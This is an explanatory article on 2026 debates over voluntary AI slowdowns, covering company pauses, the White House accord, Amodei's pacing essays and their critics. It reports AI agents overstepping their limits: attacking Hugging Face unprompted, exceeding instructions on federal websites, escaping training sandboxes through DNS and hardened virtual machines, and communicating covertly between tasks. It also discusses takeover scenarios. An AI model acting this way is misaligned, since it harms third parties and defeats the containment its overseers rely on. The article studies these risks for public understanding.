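# Are partial, voluntary slowdowns of AI enough against the risk of human extinction?

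## What is being debated and the terms it uses

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Researchers have argued about it for decades, and in 2026 it became an ordinary political issue. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the leading American developers, called for slower development, as did leaders at Google. Some companies also took or promised steps such as short delays and access for outside evaluators. No law required these steps, and each covered only part of what AI developers do. Among people who take the risk seriously, some see such steps as the best available option, while others think only binding limits, probably international ones, could be enough.

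In this debate, a pause means stopping a defined part of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Both terms usually apply to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

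### Why some researchers think AI could kill everyone

The argument starts from how developers make today's AI models. They train a model by adjusting an enormous array of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Researchers cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

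Eliezer Yudkowsky described in TIME in March 2023 what a very capable system with the wrong aims would do. He had by then worked on the problem for some twenty years. If the system's aims gave no weight to human life, he argued, it could use people as material for something else, even without hating them. He did not expect such a system to stay inside computers for long, because it could order physical work over the internet, and he compared human resistance to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. This is an extreme case of loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Yudkowsky argued that alignment would have to work on the first attempt that mattered because, unlike failures in other fields of engineering, a failure here would leave nobody to learn from it.

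Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with shrinking human involvement. It could shorten the time available for getting alignment right. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI had not reached this point and might never do so, but that recursive self-improvement could raise the risk of losing control. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, went further in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, arguing that if models are more capable than the people who design them, then by definition people have lost the ability to impose their will on them. That conclusion holds only if alignment fails or arrives late, because a more capable system with the right aims would still do what people wanted.

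Some critics were unconvinced that AI would soon improve itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. By September, Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

Estimates of the danger vary widely, even among people who accept the argument's outline. Yudkowsky called universal death the "obvious" result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Noah Smith, 2026) describes a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% to 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, of extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The average was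 15% to 20% because a minority gave very high figures. These estimates are all personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and nobody can check them against a track record.

Extinction is only one of the harms under discussion. Amodei's list includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A measure that substantially reduces those risks may do little to prevent loss of control.

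### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- A week later: Yudkowsky explained in TIME that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little.
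- The following years: Developers adopted scaling policies, company rules that tie the building of stronger models to safeguards, though Anthropic later dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times reported in *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).
- 2025: The Future of Life Institute opened a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which has since drawn more than 134,000 signatures.
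- June 2026: Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, and the count soon passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
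- Summer 2026: OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions to do so, and Amodei later gave the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his essay, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).
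- 29 September 2026: Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Coxon's resignation did the most to bring the subject to public attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that colleagues sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and were not saying so as a marketing stunt. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but defended Anthropic as trying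 its best.

Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Smith reported that the draft included 20-year prison sentences. The Trump administration already opposed a pause. On the day of the resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, doubted the companies' sincerity because OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, Axios reported.

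Little in Coxon's warning was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. Smith could not say why news of this resignation spread so much further, but guessed that a recent AI proof of a famous mathematical problem contributed. As evidence about extinction risk, the posts add one more insider's judgement to those already public. Their political effect is hard to separate from that of other events that month. The chief executives' calls came four days later, but Amodei attributed his own change of mind to other causes.

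### How binding a measure is, and how much it covers

"Voluntary" and "partial" describe different weaknesses, though people often treat them as the same. A voluntary measure is a promise that no court, regulator or treaty partner can enforce. A partial measure covers only some developers, countries or stages of development. A measure can have either weakness without the other. The White House accord covered six large companies, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". State laws, such as the three whose sponsors issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), are binding but partial, because a state can enforce them only against companies within its jurisdiction.

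The measures under discussion are spread widely over both scales:

| Measure | How binding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to parts of its frontier development, summer 2026 | The company's own decision, which it can reverse | One company, some of its work |
| Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's | Public promise | One company; adds checking, sets no speed |
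| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies |
| Six-month pause, 2023 letter | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if labs refuse | All labs, but only training beyond GPT-4 |
| State frontier safety laws | Law | Developers within reach of those states |
| Sanders's proposed pause and ban | Federal law, if Congress passes it | Developers under US law |
| International speed limit on self-improvement | Agreement between governments, if they can check it | Participating countries, one kind of development |
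| Yudkowsky's moratorium | International agreement backed by force | Every country and every large training run |

A measure's coverage has several parts, and it can be wide in one and narrow in another. Amodei thought the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Every government could sign such a ban without limiting AI self-improvement. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that join them, but he wanted the members of his proposed treaty to be willing to destroy a data centre in a country that had stayed out.

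Some tools have no fixed place on either scale. A compute cap, which limits the computing power developers may use for training or for AI research, could be one company's internal rule or a clause in a treaty. The same is true of a waiting period, a set time during which a developer may not use a new model to help build later ones.

Gaps in coverage matter because developers compete. A developer's lead is the amount of time it is ahead of the next one. If the leading developer slows down alone, it uses up its lead, and a rival not covered by the slowdown then sets the pace at the frontier. Martin described Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. One response is a conditional pause, in which a developer promises to stop only if named others do the same. This protects the developer's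 lead, but the developer does not stop until the others agree.

### Three meanings of "adequate"

A measure could count as adequate because it lowers extinction risk at all, because it lowers the risk by more than the alternatives would, or because it brings the risk down to a level that people could accept. Invented numbers show how far apart these tests are. Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody does anything, and a voluntary slowdown would cut it to 8%. Suppose also that a strict treaty would cut it to 1%, but that a campaign for the treaty has only a one in ten chance of success and leaves the risk at 10% if it fails. The expected risk from campaigning for the treaty is then

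0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%.

The slowdown lowers the risk more than the campaign for a treaty does, but it leaves a risk of 8%, eight times what someone with a 1% ceiling would tolerate. If the treaty's chance of success rises above about 22%, the campaign becomes the better choice, even though the slowdown is just as effective as before. This calculation is for a choice between the two, but they may not be rivals. A slowdown could make a treaty more likely by giving governments time, or less likely by making the problem look solved.

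Keeping these tests apart helps explain the 2023 dispute over the open letter calling for a six-month AI moratorium. Both sides agreed that six months was too short to solve the problem, but they disagreed over whether that was a reason not to sign. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", and he respected the people who had signed. He did not sign because he was asking what it would take for humanity to survive, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but that a pause could help to direct political will towards it. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed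 a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and hearings in the US Congress among the developments since the letter.

The letter's test of acceptable risk applied to the AI systems that would follow the pause. The signatories wanted safety protocols that would make those systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The 2025 call set a similar test for ending the prohibition, requiring broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Neither text gives a figure for tolerable risk.

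Amodei makes a different kind of claim for pacing. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers spent it on alignment. He describes the size of the reduction but not how much risk would remain. Critics can therefore accept his claim and still find the remaining risk intolerable, but they contradict it if they doubt that the extra time would produce much alignment.

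Bessent said that if the United States paused and China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", which makes an American pause worse than no pause, whatever it did for safety at home. His argument depends on how China would respond, not on how much a pause would help American alignment research. The case for pacing over pausing also often depends on what pacing is compared with. Martin described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will. People who share that belief don't see an indefinite ban as a real option, so for them pacing only has to be better than an unrestrained race. The signatories of the 2023 letter did not share it, and pointed out that society had already halted other dangerous technologies, including human cloning. People who find that precedent convincing have to compare pacing with a ban.

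## What companies and the White House promised in 2026

The first slowdowns of 2026 were reactions to accidents. Promises about future conduct followed in September and November. The important terms of each measure are who it binds, what it requires, when it starts and ends, who checks compliance, and what happens if a company breaks it.

### Two pauses after the summer's accidents

OpenAI acted first. The main record is its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The company slowed down because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and because there was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk rules. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.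 It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

Some restrictions lasted longer than the two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date, while the company did smaller runs to collect evidence of alignment. Much of Astra's training and testing was also waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to those systems.

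OpenAI also adopted a rule for future incidents. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert and have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. In OpenAI's wording, staff stop the work, although Nolan (2026) described the pause as automatic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of the company's stronger models.

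Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute. It is less clear how much training stopped. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, describes a narrower measure, in which Anthropic froze the settings of some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, though Nolan says the reassignment began in April, before the incidents.

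Both companies asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to review what had gone wrong, but not to confirm how much training had stopped or for how long. Neither company had promised a pause of a particular length, so each could restart when it chose.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of 12 September was much broader, but only the first of its three steps was a commitment. In that step, each frontier company admits a team of embedded evaluators from a group such as METR. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They also report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," Amodei wrote, and he asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

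Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank. The evaluators in his outline only verify and report, and no regulator enforces Anthropic's promise to admit them.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. In the third step, the United States and other democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance.

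Anthropic cannot carry out either of these later steps alone, and Amodei put them forward as proposals. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in order. On 12 September, the company committed only to letting outsiders watch its work, which does not by itself slow that work.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. It also restates the plan with a more specific third step, in which the United States would pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China.

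### What the other chief executives endorsed

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all publicly supported slower AI development. That position leaves open how much slower it should be, how to measure the pace, when the slowdown would start, and whether a company would slow down before its rivals did. The document their companies signed later that month settles none of this, because it contains no speed limit.

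Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, as companies, had both endorsed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, within hours of its publication. But the letter asks only for the means to slow down, so a company can support it and keep training at full speed until those means exist and somebody decides to use them.

Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. The delay might spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't limit training, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time.

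### OpenAI's pause in September and October

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online.

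北京商报 reports a more recent trigger. On 20 September an agent working on a search task found a gap in the network filters of its training environment and reached a public chatbot outside through the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company considered the escape less serious than earlier incidents but still treated it as a warning. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI was dealing with both problems in the same week.

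As well as training, the pause covered evaluation of the latest models and any internal use of them that involved tools, according to 北京商报. ChatGPT and the public service that lets other developers use OpenAI's models kept running as normal. OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened, and planned a new run with more alignment work.

OpenAI set a condition for ending the pause but no date. Condon reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

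OpenAI accompanied the restart with a post on 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, about the new safeguards. The company had built an offline environment for training and testing, with several layers of isolation, and then had its strongest models attack those layers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

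The two announcements came four weeks apart, which is the best available measure of how long the pause lasted. In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the Utah broadcaster KSL reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The report does not mention pretraining, so it is unclear whether pretraining ever stopped.

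### The White House accord of 29 September

Four days after OpenAI announced its pause, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so despite its name, the accord is about frontier models in general, not specifically superintelligence in the usual sense.

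The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. The chief executives of Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. No Chinese developer signed. The signatories stated that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

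Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino lists as follows:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
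2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Each company appoints its own auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of that company's board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Deutscher pointed out that the six companies had already adopted several of the measures. She added that existing controls had not always worked, since the model behind the Hugging Face attack had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

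None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train models, how much computing power it may use, or how soon it may use one model to help build the next. The accord could still slow development indirectly, because a serious problem may take time to fix and monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. In August OpenAI estimated that its own monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. But although the accord requires a company to fix problems, the company can keep training while it does so.

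The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories accepted them without waiting for legal requirements. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

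That month, Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Trump also talked about forming a ten-person AI safety committee. But he ruled out slowing down. After meeting Xi, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, Condon reported.

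### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for federal AI legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken in line with them. He hoped to "formalize" these steps over time. Two of them directly affect how fast the company works.

The larger slowdown is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing it on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The company had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It planned to use the delay mainly to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could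 copy and run. Amodei stressed that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, which sets it apart from the pauses earlier in the year.

Anthropic's delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay covers the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic can still put existing models through later stages of training or use them in research. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked how anyone could know that the pause was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving its computing power to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Checking the claim also seems to be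 part of the embedded evaluators' role, which includes verifying the company's commitments.

The other step is a 14-day waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait that long before using the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later ones. Lotz reported that Amodei called the waiting period experimental and described it as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The restriction covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could still use the new model for safety research during the wait. It applies to each qualifying model separately, so the total delay depends on how many such models Anthropic trains.

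Anthropic also moved "a significant number" of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, according to a passage in the essay that RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out. These researchers are separate from the 150 product engineers, who moved to security.

In the same essay, Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the most far-reaching promise in either essay, but it depends entirely on what the company believes.

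### The measures compared

Every measure in the table is voluntary, so the last column lists the consequences, if any, for a company that abandons it. The table omits the second and third steps of Amodei's plan because nobody has committed to them yet.

| Measure | Coverage | Duration | Outside checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its newest models planned for release, and some other research | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | METR reviewed the incident | None; OpenAI could restart at will |
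| Anthropic's summer pause | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | METR to review the incidents | None; Anthropic could restart at will |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's safety practices, models and training processes; no speed limit | Ongoing; promised on 12 September and under way by 30 November | The evaluators are the check | Evaluators can report a breach |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its latest models; public products unaffected | About four weeks, from 25 September to 23 October | OpenAI judged for itself when to resume | None; OpenAI could restart at will |
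| White House accord | Six companies; controls and audits, with no speed limit | Open-ended, from 29 September | An outside auditor that each company appoints | None in law; "morally binding" |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Falls within the embedded evaluators' role | None beyond what evaluators or staff might disclose |
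| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models' capabilities | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Falls within the embedded evaluators' role | None beyond what evaluators or staff might disclose |

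## The case for incremental steps

People who defend the steps the companies took in 2026 argue that even a modest slowdown is worth having. In their view, the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and careful work takes time. They also argue that time is worth more now than it was a few years ago because today's models are useful for safety research. Amodei makes the fullest version of this argument in his two essays, and adds that a complete stop would be both impossible to arrange and a mistake.

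### How much depends on the builders

Amodei has thought since he entered the field that people can change the odds of an AI disaster, though some people at the time saw those odds as fixed, like a roll of the dice. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on how well its developer builds and tests safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI is also likely to be one of the best defences against AI built carelessly by others. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risk "very small", though not zero.

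The summer's accidents somewhat support the claim that care matters. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it learned this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Closer supervision could have caught the problem much earlier.

The claim that enough care makes the risk very small is much stronger. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that careless developers could make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not think the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei lists mechanisms by which care could lower the risk, but they don't show by how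 much. Hubinger had acknowledged in September that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects AI to go extremely well if people show even moderate prudence, because moderate prudence across a whole modern civilisation adds up to an enormous effort. Mowshowitz replied that Ball does not expect superintelligence to take the form that Mowshowitz and others expect. Familiar engineering practice could do much to make AI safe if Ball is right about superintelligence, but otherwise people would be relying on methods developed for weaker systems to control much stronger ones.

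People can also favour incremental steps without believing that the danger will end up small. Amodei's original aim for Anthropic was to make the overall risk lower than it would have been without the company. A measure can do that and still leave a large risk. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports preparing for a slowdown, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic needs to claim that the danger will end up small in order to justify competing at the frontier.

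### What an extra year could buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk a great deal. He also thinks time is short. In September, he worried that a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to twelve months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

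Models are also becoming research tools. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that safety progress takes time at every stage of AI development. Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do work that human researchers would otherwise do, can produce more progress in the same period. Thomas listed other uses for the time, including better methods for seeing inside models, practice for independent auditors, thorough investigations of individual incidents and preparation against biological attacks.

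If safety research continues at its current speed while each step up in capability takes twice as long, developers can do twice as much safety research before each step. The gain is smaller if slower capability growth also delays the tools that safety researchers use.

Amodei's account of 2023 is open to dispute. Holden Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment from the best models of that year. Karnofsky, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, also thought it hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce catastrophically dangerous models. If he was right, the case for using extra time was already strong three years before Amodei accepted it.

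Extra time also helps only if companies spend it on safety. In August, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 people were working on the alignment and control problems that self-improving AI would raise. He thought hiring would be too slow to fix this, so the company's leaders would have to move people from other projects. With so few people on these problems, OpenAI would spend most of an extra year on other work. In November, Amodei announced a transfer of Anthropic researchers from capabilities to safety, the kind of change Shavit wanted at OpenAI.

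Some critics think that even a well-used year or two would be far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour does not remove the danger and that the driver has to stop. Amodei claims that researchers learn more about the dangers as they study current models, so slowing down may let them recognise a danger in time. The two disagree about how quickly alignment research can make progress. Eli Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he still counts Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction.

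### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

In an earlier essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that the forces driving AI progress were too powerful to stop, but that people could still affect the order in which companies build things and how they release them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as a commitment to keep racing. By September, Amodei thought that the industry could and should slow down, but he still opposed stopping.

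He gave three reasons in November: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

These reasons count against different kinds of stop. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to stop while they continue, but a much weaker reason to oppose a stop they join. The benefits of AI count most against a permanent ban. Thomas thinks few measures would do more than delay those benefits, though for someone with a fatal illness a delay of several years may be as bad as a ban. The belief that people can build AI safely depends on the unproven claim about careful development that Mowshowitz questions. Lifland would rather pause AI research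 as soon as possible to seek an agreement with China, then resume slowly if negotiations failed.

### The race to the top

Amodei also argues that one company's voluntary steps can influence other companies, through what he calls a "race to the top". The idea is that one company shows a responsible practice is workable, and competition then pushes others to adopt it. The term does not refer to hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

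Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular practice they considered responsible. When candidates accept an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates do, he writes, rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Other companies can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its public reports on risk can help society oversee the industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works through many separate decisions and people therefore underestimate it.

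A company can exert this pressure from any position, but Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, because the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz bases his second objection on that acknowledgement. He argues that Anthropic's effort to stay in front encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If the industry's best safety practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, then the race speeds up development without making it safe enough. Since the race to the top also works from second place, Anthropic could slow down and keep some of its influence. Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism, but worries that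 candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He also considers the company's record mixed, since it has only sometimes done the right thing when that meant a sacrifice.

One possible reply is that OpenAI, Google and others would be racing anyway, so Anthropic speeds up the race less than the objection suggests. CA23 (2026), who calls the strategy deeply flawed in the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, also lists among the arguments in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Neither reply shows that the benefit outweighs the acceleration. That depends on how much later dangerous AI would arrive if Anthropic were not at the front and how much worse its rivals'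 practices would be, and nobody has measured either.

Events in September suggest that one company's voluntary step may encourage wider action. Seventeen days after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, six companies signed the White House accord. Amodei presents the accord as support for similar steps across the industry. But it lets each company appoint its own auditor, and all six were already under pressure to act after the summer's accidents.

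The race to the top is also a better argument for evaluators than for slowdowns, because competition is likely to spread evaluation more easily. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy but keeps its place in the race, whereas one that copies a delay gives up part of its lead. Amodei does not rely on competition alone, since he wants legislation to cover both evaluation and slowdowns.

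Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also doubts that the industry should police itself, an objection that applies even if Amodei is sincere.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Support for preparing a slowdown extends well beyond Amodei. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to back work between countries on the technical methods and rules that people would need to slow automated AI development on purpose. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing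 down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They proposed no speed limit, did not specify what should trigger a slowdown, and did not mention extinction.

By 19 September, the number of signatories had grown from 1,171 to 1,386. An early count by Andrew Trask found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%), as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). Trask based the percentages on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. The statement is good evidence of agreement among senior people at rival companies, but not of what most employees think.

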